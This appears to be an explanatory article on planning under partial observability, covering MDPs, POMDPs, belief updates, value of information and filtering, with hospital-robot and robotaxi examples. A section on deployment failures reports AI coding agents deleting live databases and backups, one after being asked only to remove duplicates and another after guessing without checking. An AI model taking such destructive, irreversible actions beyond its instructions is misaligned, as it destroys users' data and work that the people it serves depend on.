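# Planning Without Full Observability: Probabilistic Models of the World, Other Agents and Shared Values

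## Full and partial observability: the basic terms

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, planning means choosing actions by predicting their likely results. Many planning methods assume full observability, which means that the planner can see everything relevant to its choice at every step. This assumption is rarely true outside board games and computer simulations. A camera may cover one corridor but not the next. Other people do not announce what they are about to do, and they often express what they want badly or not at all.

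Planning under partial observability is the study of how to act well without being able to observe the full state of the world. The planner assigns a probability to each of many possible descriptions of the world and looks for the action that does best on average across them. Engineers first applied these methods to physical facts, such as wear inside a machine, but the same mathematics can represent uncertainty about what other agents will do and what people value.

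### A robot on its way to a ward

A hospital robot is carrying medicine from the pharmacy to a ward at night. It does not know whether a door on its route is locked, whether a porter it meets in the corridor will give way, or whether the ward would prefer a fast delivery or a quiet one. The lock is a fact about the world, the porter is another agent, and the ward's preference is a matter of values. All three affect how well the trip goes, and the robot cannot fully observe any of them with its sensors.

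The example is invented, but it resembles real cases. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) describes the basement of a Danish hospital where mobile robots hauled heavy carts for the kitchen staff. The porters gained nothing from the robots and lost time behind them in narrow hallways. Some would not adjust, and it was not uncommon for frustrated workers to switch the robots off or lock them in rooms. Eight of the 16 kitchen workers in the study did some of the robots' jobs themselves because they could not rely on the machines. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup also cite *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008), a study of an autonomous delivery robot in a hospital, for the point that staff saw the same machine differently depending on how much disturbance their ward accepted.

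### Agents, states and observations

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts. Roli counts humans, robots and even thermostats as agents in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. An action is one of the things the agent can do at a given moment. For example, a robot may be able to drive on, wait or turn back.

The state is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what happens next or how good it is. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* compare it to the positions and momenta of classical mechanics, which, given the forces at work, are enough to predict an object's motion without knowing its past. For the robot, the state must include its own location, the lock and whatever about the porter determines whether he gives way. It must also include the ward's preference, which moves nothing in the corridor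 but determines whether a fast and noisy arrival is a good outcome. The state does not include the colour of the walls, because that affects neither what happens nor how good it is.

An observation is the information an agent receives from its sensors, tools or messages at a given moment. Under full observability, each observation reveals the whole state, while under partial observability some of the state stays hidden. An example from *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey first published in 1999, shows how strong an assumption full observability is. With full observability, an office robot that fetches mail and coffee always knows whether mail is waiting in the mailroom, even when the mail arrives while the robot is elsewhere. More realistically, the robot has to go to the mailroom and check. In the survey's version, its sensor then misses waiting mail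 8% of the time and reports mail that is not there 5% of the time.

A policy is a rule that says what the agent does given what it knows. In the most general case that means everything it has seen and done so far, and Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, in *Planning Under Uncertainty*, accordingly define a policy as a mapping from the observable history to an action. To compare policies a designer needs a score. The reward is a number for each step, positive for a delivery, say, and negative for a collision. The return is the total reward over a run. Since chance plays a part, the same policy can earn different returns on different days, and the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the ways things might go. (Textbooks often call this the policy's "value", a word that invites confusion once people's values enter the problem.)

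### The Markov decision process

The standard model of planning with full observability is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which actions have chance outcomes but the agent always knows the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition model T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s.

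A model is Markov if the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system it describes. If some part of the past still matters, the modeller can usually add it to the state, which makes the model larger.

When a process has no fixed end, the plain sum of rewards may be infinite. The usual repair is to discount, which makes the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with a discount factor γ of at least 0 and below 1. One can read γ as the probability that the process continues for another step. The best expected return obtainable from a state s, written V*(s), then satisfies the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

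V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ]

The best action is the one with the highest immediate reward plus the discounted average of the best expected return from the states it may lead to. V* appears on both sides of the equation, so it can't be computed directly from the right-hand side. But there is one such equation for each state, and together they have exactly one solution. Value iteration finds it by starting from any guess for V*, computing the right-hand side for every state, using the results as the next guess, and repeating until the values settle.

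David Poole and Alan Mackworth give a small example in the textbook section *Decision Processes*. Sam is either healthy or sick, and each weekend he either parties or relaxes. Partying earns 10 when he is healthy and 2 when he is sick, while relaxing earns 7 when he is healthy and 0 when he is sick. If he is healthy, he has a 30% chance of falling sick if he parties and a 5% chance if he relaxes. If he is sick, he has a 10% chance of recovering if he parties and a 50% chance if he relaxes. With a discount factor γ of 0.8, value iteration converges to 35.71 for healthy and 23.81 for sick. When Sam is healthy, partying is worth 10 + 0.8 × (0.7 × 35.71 + 0.3 × 23.81) = 35.71 and relaxing is worth 35.10. When he is sick, relaxing is worth 23.81 and partying 22.00. The optimal policy is therefore to party when healthy and relax when sick.

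The equation does not depend on how the agent reached s. Two agents with different pasts who arrive in the same state face the same probabilities and rewards, so the same action is best for both. Kaelbling and colleagues credit Ronald Howard with the proof that, in the discounted problem with no end date, one fixed rule from states to actions is optimal from every starting point. (With a deadline, the rule may also depend on the time left, since on the last step there are no later rewards to consider.) The argument assumes both the Markov condition, which makes the current state sufficient for choosing well, and full observability, which lets the agent know that state. If Sam cannot tell a hangover from the start of an illness, the two-line policy is still correct, but Sam cannot follow it.

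### When part of the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent must infer from observations. Kaelbling and colleagues extend the MDP tuple with a set of possible observations and an observation model, which gives the probability of each observation for a given action and resulting state. The mail sensor's 8% and 5% error rates are an observation model.

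Kaelbling and colleagues note that a robot navigating an office building would do the same thing in every place that looks the same if it treated its latest observation as the state. Adding some randomness to its choices helps a little, because it can break the robot out of loops. To act really well, the robot needs memory, since it may have to remember what it passed two turns ago to work out which of two identical corridors it is in. A POMDP agent keeps that memory as a belief, a probability distribution over possible states given all it has observed and done, and its policy depends on the belief rather than the state.

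The agent revises a belief with Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e)

The probability of h after seeing e is the probability of h before seeing e, multiplied by the probability of e if h is true, and divided by the overall probability of e. If a friend looks at a fair die hidden under a cup and truthfully reports an even number, the probability of a six rises from 1/6 to (1/6 × 1) / (1/2) = 1/3.

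### Hidden facts and chance

Partial observability is different from randomness, but the two are easy to confuse because the same probabilities describe both. Before the friend looks, the die under the cup shows a six with probability 1/6, and a fair die that nobody has thrown yet will also come up six with probability 1/6. Someone who must bet at once, with no chance to look or ask, has no reason to care which die the bet is on. The difference matters when the bettor can look first, because a peek under the cup would reveal a number that is already settled, while the unthrown die has no result to reveal yet.

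An MDP's transition model can describe chance events that haven't happened yet, like the die not yet thrown, but an MDP has no way to represent uncertainty about a fact that is settled but hidden, like the die under the cup. A designer can force a hidden fact into the transition model, but the results may be poor. Suppose the hospital robot's designer leaves the lock out of the state and writes instead that the door opens on most attempts. Each push then has the same chance of success, however many have failed before it. If pushing was the best action the first time, it is the best every time after, so the robot keeps pushing at a locked door. If the lock is a hidden part of the state, one failure makes "locked" much more probable, and after one or two the robot takes another route.

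Most real cases mix hidden facts with chance. Whether the door is locked now is a hidden fact, while whether someone will lock it in the next minute is, from the robot's point of view, chance. The porter has a settled tendency to give way or not, which the robot cannot see, but he also varies from one meeting to the next. In *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Monahan (1982) describes a POMDP as a problem in which the decision maker knows all the probabilities and lacks only the current state. He assigns problems with unknown probabilities to a separate body of work. This distinction depends on how the state is defined. If the state includes everything that affects what happens next, it includes the porter's tendency and the ward's preference, and both become hidden facts about which the robot can gather evidence.

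### Where the assumption came from

Early AI planning assumed even more than an MDP does. It assumed that the agent knows the initial state for certain and can predict exactly what its own actions and any outside events will do, which Boutilier and colleagues call the omniscience assumption. A classical planner can therefore compute every later state in advance, so its plan is a fixed sequence of actions that the agent can carry out without sensors.

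*Exact Solution Methods*, a chapter of a textbook on decision-making algorithms, traces MDPs to the 1950s and Bellman's work. MDPs dropped the assumption that an action has one certain effect. An action can have several outcomes, and a plan must specify what to do after each, but the agent still sees which outcome occurred. Howard pictured an MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads. Monahan's survey adds fog to the pond, so that the frog is no longer sure which pad it is on.

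The idea of partial observability came in the 1960s from control theory and operations research, the mathematical study of how to run industrial and military systems. Monahan credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, addressed the general problem in which both the effects of an action and the present state are uncertain, and Masanao Aoki formulated similar problems at about the same time. Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik published *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* in 1973. They used the example of machine maintenance, where the controller sees only outputs that are probabilistically related to the machine's internal condition.

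AI researchers took up this work much later. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994) presented the POMDP to them as a model from operations research that gave a formal basis to problems they already cared about. Five years later, Boutilier and colleagues reported that most recent AI work on MDPs still explicitly assumed full observability.

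### Why designers still assume it

The theory of hidden states is thus some sixty years old, and designers who leave it aside mostly do so for practical reasons. The first is the amount of computation it requires. As Monahan notes, the solution of a finite MDP is a table with one action per state, whereas a POMDP's policy must cover a continuum of beliefs. Fast exact methods exist for discounted MDPs and are still improving. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) speeds up exact solution in strongly polynomial time, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the inputs have. In the textbook chapter *Making Complex Decisions*, Russell and Norvig write that we cannot avoid POMDPs "because the real world is one", but that finding an optimal policy for a general POMDP is PSPACE-hard,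 or at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Approximate methods can handle much larger problems than exact ones, but they take more effort to build and check.

A policy that depends only on the current state needs no memory, and an engineer can test it one state at a time. If the policy must also depend on the past, the same camera view may require different actions on different days, and the number of cases to test grows with the length of the history.

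Teaching probably also plays some part. Like many courses, the textbook part *Sequential Problems* begins with a known model and a fully observable environment. It relaxes both assumptions later, so a reader who stops early takes the first case to be the normal one.

Some of the environments where agents learn are fully observable. In chess, both players see the whole board, and a program can record the few facts the board doesn't show, such as whether a king has already moved. A physics simulator already stores the position of every object to compute the next instant, so it can pass the complete state to the agent. A delivery robot trained in such a simulator can learn a policy that needs to know whether the door ahead is locked, but in the hospital nothing supplies that information.

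## Finding out whether hidden information matters

Some of the state is hidden from almost every agent, and most of what is hidden makes no difference. The delivery robot doesn't know what the night nurse is reading and has no use for the information. A hidden fact matters when an agent that knew it would act differently and do better. A builder can look for such facts before choosing a planning method, in four steps:

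1. List everything the best action depends on.
2. Mark each item as seen, seen late, seen with noise or never seen.
3. Look for two situations that look the same to the agent but call for different actions.
4. Estimate how much better the agent would do if it knew the hidden item before acting.

### Listing and marking

The list of hidden information should start from the agent's decisions. A builder who starts from the sensors will list what they detect and leave out what is hidden. For each decision, it helps to ask people who do the same job what they would want to know first, since porters, for example, know which doors the night staff lock.

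Goals are especially easy to overlook. In *Towards Unified Alignment Between Agents, Humans, and Environment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 19 benchmarks for AI agents and classed 16 as partially observable, but their table lists none in which the agent had to work out what its user wanted. Most benchmarks spell out the task.

For the hospital robot's choice of route, the list might begin like this:

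| The best route depends on | Mark | How the robot finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Its battery charge | Seen | It can read the charge at any time |
| Its position | Seen with noise | It estimates this from its cameras and wheels |
| Whether the door is locked | Seen late | It pushes the door, after choosing the route |
| Whether the porter tends to give way | Never seen | It sees only what he does at each meeting |
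| Whether the ward prefers speed or quiet | Never seen | Staff may complain, or may say nothing |

Each mark describes an item in relation to a particular decision. The lock is marked "seen late" for the choice of route because the robot learns about it only at the door. When the robot then chooses between pushing again and turning back, the failed push has already given it evidence about the lock.

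A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows why the decision matters. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had stepped out between two vehicles in a queue. According to a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigators, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph school zone, and the child reported minor injuries. Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, reported Waymo's defence of the braking. The company said that the car had slowed to 6 mph before contact, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), also looked at the car's behaviour before it braked, opening an investigation into whether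 it had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. The child was in view when the car braked, but when it chose its speed it had only indirect evidence that a child might step out, such as the school, the hour and the line of stopped cars.

"Seen with noise" includes outdated records and wrong answers from people, as well as faulty sensor readings. A door marked "open" on a map was open on the day of the survey, but may have changed since. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The car correctly identified the information it needed and asked a remote helper whether this was a school bus with active signals. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, but the helper replied "No", and the car acted on that answer and drove past. Nobody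 was hurt.

### The value of perfect information

The door on the robot's short route is locked with probability 0.4. The short route takes 4 minutes if the door is open and 14 if it is locked, because the robot then has to turn back and go round. The long route avoids the door and always takes 7 minutes.

| Plan | Door open (0.6) | Door locked (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the map and take the short route | 4 | 14 | 8.0 |
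| Take the long route | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| See the lock first, then choose | 4 | 7 | 5.2 |

A planner that relies on a map marked "open" predicts a 4-minute trip, but its trips average 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 14 = 8.0 minutes. The assumption is reasonable, since the door is usually open. Kaelbling and colleagues note that an agent can sometimes safely ignore its uncertainty and act as if the most likely state were the true one. Here, doing so takes a minute longer per trip than always going the long way.

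The value of perfect information is the improvement in the best achievable average if the agent learns the hidden fact before it chooses. With t(s, a) for the time that route a takes in state s, it is

minₐ Σₛ P(s) t(s, a) − Σₛ P(s) minₐ t(s, a)

In the first term the agent picks one route for all states, and in the second it picks the best route for each. For the door, the difference is 7.0 − 5.2 = 1.8 minutes. (With rewards in place of times, "min" becomes "max" and the two terms change places.) The result is never negative, because an agent that learns the fact can always ignore it. It is also an upper limit on the average benefit of a check, so no sensor or phone call about the lock can save more than 1.8 minutes per trip on average, and one that is sometimes wrong will generally save less.

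The planner with the map takes 2.8 minutes longer than one with perfect sight. It can save one of those minutes without new information, by taking the 0.4 into account and going the long way, but it needs new information to save the other 1.8.

The 0.4 is itself an estimate. If the door is locked with probability p, the short route averages 4 + 10p minutes, which equals the long route's 7 when p is 0.3. Below 0.3, the planner with the map picks the right route, though for the wrong reason. At p = 0.2, for example, the short route averages 6 minutes, so the planner's assumption does no harm, but seeing the lock would still save 1.4 minutes on average. The value of perfect information peaks at 2.1 minutes when p is 0.3 and the two routes tie, and it falls to zero as the door becomes certain to be open or certain to be locked. A builder with a few weeks of door records may not be able to tell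 0.4 from 0.5, but only needs to know whether p is above or below 0.3 to choose a route.

The calculation so far treats every minute as equally important. If a patient needs the medicine within ten minutes, a 14-minute trip is much more than twice as bad as a 7-minute one, so the calculation should score each trip by the harm to the patient.

Longer tasks need more than a single value-of-information calculation. Kaelbling and colleagues describe optimal behaviour in a POMDP as similar to such a calculation but more complex, because the agent must weigh what an action reveals together with its reward and its effect on the state. A developer with a simulator can roughly estimate the value of hidden information by giving it to one version of the agent, withholding it from another, and comparing their average returns.

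### Look-alike states and policies without memory

The robot meets the door once per trip, so its losses are limited. An agent that has no memory and faces the same ambiguity at every step can do far worse. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved this with a two-state example in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994).

A simple example has two states, a left room and a right room that look identical. In the left room, the action "go right" earns a reward R and takes the agent to the right room. In the right room, "go right" gives a reward of −R and the agent stays where it is. "Go left" works the same way with the rooms swapped. An agent that can tell the rooms apart changes rooms and earns R at every step.

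A memoryless policy, which depends only on the latest observation, must take the same action in both rooms unless it is random. An agent that always goes right earns R at most once, then bumps into the wall of the right room forever. Tossing a coin is better, because gains and losses cancel out on average. Alternating between the two actions is much better still, because at worst the agent loses R on the first step and earns R on every later step.

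| Policy | Discounted return | With R = 1, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees which room it is in | R / (1 − γ) | 10 |
| Always the same action, from the better starting room | R − γR / (1 − γ) | −8 |
| Coin toss at each step | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates, from the worse starting room | −R + γR / (1 − γ) | 8 |

Alternating needs very little memory. After "go right", the agent is in the right room wherever it started, so it can work out where it is from its last action alone.

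Singh and colleagues state that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. This is partly a matter of scale, since multiplying all the rewards enlarges any loss. More importantly, the best fixed action in their example earns the lowest possible reward at every step after the first, while an agent that sees the full state always earns the highest. They conclude that there is no basis for the general hope that methods built for MDPs will get only gradually worse as more of the state becomes hidden. The example does not show how often such losses occur.

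Training does not necessarily expose the problem. TD(0), a standard learning algorithm, estimates the return from each observation partly from its estimate for the next one. In another example from the same paper, two observations lead, with no immediate reward, to states that look alike. A reward of 2 always follows one step later after the first observation, but not after the second. TD(0) gives both observations the same estimate, so a builder who inspects the learned estimates finds no sign of missing information.

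To search for look-alikes in a working system, a builder can group logged moments by what the agent observed and check whether the best action, in hindsight, varied within a group. Logs don't include cases that haven't happened yet, so to find rare ones the builder has to go back to the list, take each item not marked "seen", and imagine the same observation with that item changed.

### Failures in deployment

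On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and ran over her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses investigation reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because it detected a slipping wheel, and it still had not recognised that someone was trapped.

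The hidden fact was the pedestrian's position. The car's body blocked its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, from much of the area where she was. Cruise said that the car had classified the collision as a side impact. The collision detector did not distinguish a side impact from a collision that left a person under the car. Pulling out of traffic may be sensible after a side impact, but it is about the worst thing to do with a person under the car.

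The car had evidence of the difference. Koopman points out that it had tracked the pedestrian and that its camera had recorded the first collision. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software discarded this history. The technical investigation found no hardware or software fault, which suggests that the weakness was in the design. The car did not need to track her to stay still, even if some Cruise staff were right that it was unrealistic to expect it to track a person through such an impact. If dragging a person is a thousand times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, staying put is better whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about one in a thousand. More information was also available within seconds, since remote staff connected to the car's video within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again.

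Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA (2025), the company said the car would have stayed stationary with the update. Cruise had ceased operations by the time the regulator closed its investigation in January 2025.

The second failure involved an LLM agent, whose actions a large language model chooses after reading its instructions, observations and past steps. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes how Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the live system behind an online course platform in February 2026. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform relies on a "state file", which is only a record of the state and can be missing or out of date.

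Grigorev had changed computers and left the file on the old one. With no record of the existing system, Terraform began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates, meanwhile copying the old file across for comparison. The agent unpacked the old file, replaced the current one with it, and decided that Terraform's "destroy" command would be the cleanest way to remove the duplicates. But the old file listed the real system, so the command deleted the database, the network and the automated backups, along with two and a half years of students' work. The hosting provider found a surviving copy and restored the data 24 hours later.

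Fortune (2026) traced the failure to a small setup mistake that caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. The hidden information was which resources the current state file described. The same command was harmless with one file and disastrous with the other, and checking the file's contents would have shown which one was in use. Grigorev took the blame for delegating the commands and for assuming that the backups were safe. His repairs address both the missing information and the damage an error can do: the state file is now in shared storage, a person reviews every plan before running it, and the database has deletion protection.

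A similar case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Jacobs (2026) reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that a coding agent deleted the company's live data and recent backups with a single call to its hosting provider, Railway. Asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only "staging", the copy used for testing, and had not checked. A language model's later explanation of an action is not always a reliable guide to its cause. On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab observed that people know the difference between production (the live system) and staging even when the programming interface handles them identically. For an agent that works through the interface, the two are look-alike states.

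### When full observability is a good approximation

The assumption is safe when the sensor readings determine the state, even if they do not show it directly. Yang and colleagues treat WebShop, a simulated shopping site, as fully observable if each observation includes the page's web address, which distinguishes pages that look alike. A builder who finds two states that look alike should first check whether one more field or a cheap sensor would distinguish them. For example, a contact switch on the hospital door that reported to the robot before it set off would change the lock from "seen late" to "seen".

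Sometimes a few recent observations are enough. For example, two camera images taken a known time apart show how fast the porter is walking, which a single image does not. The builder can then treat the last few observations and actions as the state and use ordinary MDP methods. This works only while the useful history is short, because ten possible observations per step already give 1,000 combinations over three steps.

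Mistakes may also be quick and easy to correct. If a locked door meant an 8-minute trip instead of 14, relying on the map would average 5.6 minutes, and knowing in advance whether the door was locked would save only 0.4. An agent that replans after every observation can often tolerate errors of that size, but it must notice them while there is still time to correct them. The Cruise car did not recognise what it had done wrong, and the two coding agents could not undo their deletions.

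Finally, a hidden fact may never change the best action. If the long route took 15 minutes, the robot should always try the short one. The lock would still make a ten-minute difference to the trip, but knowing about it in advance would not help. Builders should test hidden items together as well as one at a time, because some change the best action only in combination. Suppose a short cut has two doors, each independently open half the time, and is worth trying only if the chance that both are open exceeds 60%. Seeing that one door is open raises that chance from 25% to 50%, so the robot should still avoid the short cut. Seeing that both are open raises it to 100%, so the robot should take it.

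These conditions hold often enough to make memoryless policies useful. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that they perform fairly well in many partially observable problems, though much depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning, a standard method that relies heavily on the Markov assumption, often does badly, while methods that optimize total reward more directly often do very well. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every problem.

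A system that passes the check can fail it later without any change to its software. If the hospital used to lock the door one night in ten, the short route averaged 5 minutes and the robot was right to rely on its map. If a new security rule means the door is locked four nights in ten, the robot will still take the short route, but that will now be the wrong choice.

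## Building a belief about the hidden state of the world

An agent needs a model of the hidden state and an update rule to keep a belief about something it cannot see, such as whether a door is locked. Kaelbling and colleagues write the model, a POMDP, as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). The first four elements define an MDP. Ω is the set of observations, and the observation model O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The agent also needs a starting belief, which gives each state a probability before the first observation.

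### Predict, then correct

Suppose the agent holds a belief b, takes action a and observes o. It updates b in two steps:

Predict: b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Correct: b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / Pr(o | a, b)

Both steps follow from Bayes' rule. With "the state is now s′" as the hypothesis and o as the evidence, the rule gives

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

In a POMDP the observation depends only on the new state and the action, so Pr(o | s′, a, b) is O(s′, a, o). To find Pr(s′ | a, b), the agent multiplies the probability that it was in s by the probability that a leads from s to s′, then sums over all s. This is the prediction step, and its result is written b̄(s′). The denominator is the sum of O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) over all s′, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It is also the probability that the agent gave to o before observing it, so a builder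 can use it to check the model.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The agent can recognise the third square, which is the goal, but the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. If the agent hits a wall, it stays where it is. It starts with probability 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. When it moves east, the prediction step gives 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30 for the four squares. It does not see the goal, so the correction step sets square 3 to zero and scales up the rest, giving 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so the agent is probably on square 4, even though that square looks the same as squares 1 and 2.

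For the hospital door there are two states, open and locked. The robot has a camera that reads the lock correctly 90% of the time in either state, and it starts with a probability of 0.4 that the door is locked. Looking at a door does not change the lock, so the prediction step leaves 0.4 as it is. If the camera reads "locked", the correction step gives

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 = 0.857

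An "open" reading gives 0.04 / 0.58 = 0.069.

The prediction step matters when time passes between readings. Suppose that in any hour staff lock an open door with probability 0.10 and unlock a locked one with probability 0.15. Without a new reading, the probability that the door is locked falls from 0.857 to 0.743 after one hour and to about 0.45 after eight. It approaches 0.4, the share of the time the door spends locked at those rates. A robot that skipped the prediction step would give last night's reading the same weight as a fresh one.

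An observation that is equally likely in every state does not change the belief. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) distinguishes this case from ordinary noise using the example of two vehicles that start from the same known point. One has an inaccurate speedometer, so its driver can infer its speed and position with some error. The other has no motion sensor, so no calculation can recover its speed.

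### Why the belief can replace the history

The update uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic for the past, meaning that if the agent has computed it properly, more detail about earlier actions and observations would add no information about the current state. Two robots that reach a belief of 0.857 through different actions and observations should therefore make the same predictions about what happens next.

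The most probable state alone would be an even shorter summary, but it is not sufficient. "Locked" is the most probable state whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.98, yet a robot has much more to gain from looking again when the probability is 0.6.

The argument holds only if the model is correct. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) derives the same update as the Bayes filter and states that its correction step assumes that, given the current state, earlier measurements provide no further information about the next measurement. Glare from a ceiling lamp breaks this assumption if the model leaves it out, because whether the camera misreads the lock then depends on whether it misread it a moment earlier, which the single number 0.857 does not record.

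### Counting the same evidence twice

Repeated readings are easiest to follow as odds, which are the probability that the door is locked divided by the probability that it is open. The odds start at 0.4 / 0.6, or 2 to 3. Each independent "locked" reading multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and each independent "open" reading divides them by 9.

| Readings so far | Odds that the door is locked | Probability |
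|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 3 | 0.400 |
| "Open" | 2 to 27 | 0.069 |
| "Locked" | 6 to 1 | 0.857 |
| "Locked" twice, independent errors | 54 to 1 | 0.982 |
| "Locked" twice, same glare | about 6.3 to 1 | 0.863 |

The last row assumes that a wrong reading repeats 95% of the time when the camera looks again from the same place. A correct reading must then repeat 99.4% of the time for the camera to remain right 90% of the time overall. A second "locked" reading is almost as likely if the door is open as if it is locked, so it multiplies the odds by only 0.994 / 0.95 = 1.05.

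A robot that treats the two readings as independent computes a probability of 0.982. That implies an error in one of every 55 such cases, but the robot will be wrong in about one of every seven. Its overconfidence grows with more frames. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a drone's object detector processes about 30 frames a second. At that rate, a third of a second of glare would repeat one error ten times and raise the odds to more than two billion to one. The robot would then need eleven independent "open" readings, instead of two, to bring the probability back down to 0.069.

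The cleanest repair is to add glare to the state so that the model predicts repeated errors. The robot can also move before it looks again. If neither is practical, the builder can weaken each reading by raising its probabilities to a power η below 1. With η = 0.5, a "locked" reading multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 9, so two copies count as one full reading. *Belief at Risk* (2026) uses this kind of weight in financial risk management, where an LLM reads evidence for which nobody could write an observation model by hand. A weight below 1 reduces the overconfidence from the LLM's judgments.

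The same mistake occurs when robots share estimates, because one robot's report may come back to it through another. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example in which two estimates of one quantity each have a variance, or average squared error, of 1. If their errors are independent, combining them properly halves the variance to 0.5. If both contain the same error, the variance stays at 1. Covariance intersection can be used when nobody knows how the errors are related. It takes a weighted average of the two estimates' precisions instead of adding the precisions, so it gives a variance of 1 in this example. The method therefore misses the reduction to 0.5 that is possible when the errors are independent.

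### Ways of storing a belief

| Form | What the agent stores | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | One probability for each state | A few distinct states | Size grows with the number of states |
| Kalman filter | A mean and a covariance | One approximate position, near-linear motion | Cannot hold two separate possibilities |
| Particle filter | Many sampled states | Several possibilities, irregular shapes | Needs very many samples when the state is large |
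| Learned latent state | A vector computed by a neural network | Images and other inputs that are hard to model | Hard to read and check |

A table represents a belief exactly, and for one door it needs only a single number, but it soon becomes too large. If the robot may be at any of 1,000 positions and each of 20 doors may be open or locked, the table has about a billion entries.

A Kalman filter avoids this by assuming the belief is a bell curve, which needs only a mean and a variance (or, in several dimensions, a covariance matrix). Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot at about 2 m along a hallway that drives 0.5 m forward. Wheel slip adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the range sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.05 m. Suppose the starting position also had a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The prediction step moves the mean to 2.5 m and adds the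 variances, 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the sensor then puts the robot at 2.6 m, the filter moves the mean part of the way towards that reading. The fraction it moves, called the Kalman gain, is the predicted variance divided by the sum of the predicted and sensor variances, 0.02 / 0.0225 = 0.89. The new mean is 2.59 m, with a standard deviation of just under 0.05 m.

When motion and measurements are linear and the noise is Gaussian, the Kalman filter is an exact Bayes filter. The extended and unscented Kalman filters approximate the belief when motion is nonlinear. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. None of these filters suits that case, because a single Gaussian would put its mean between the two floors.

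A particle filter stores a sample of possible states. For the door, it might start with 1,000 particles, of which 400 have the door locked. It updates each particle with the transition model, then weights it by the probability of the observation. After a "locked" reading, the locked particles have a total weight of 400 × 0.9 = 360 and the open ones 600 × 0.1 = 60, so the probability that the door is locked is 360/420 = 0.857, as before. The filter then draws a new sample in proportion to the weights. This works for a belief of any shape, but if no particle is near the true state, reweighting cannot create one. Gammelli and colleagues note that many robots combine two methods, using a particle filter or grid while they are unsure where they are and a Kalman filter once they have settled on one hypothesis.

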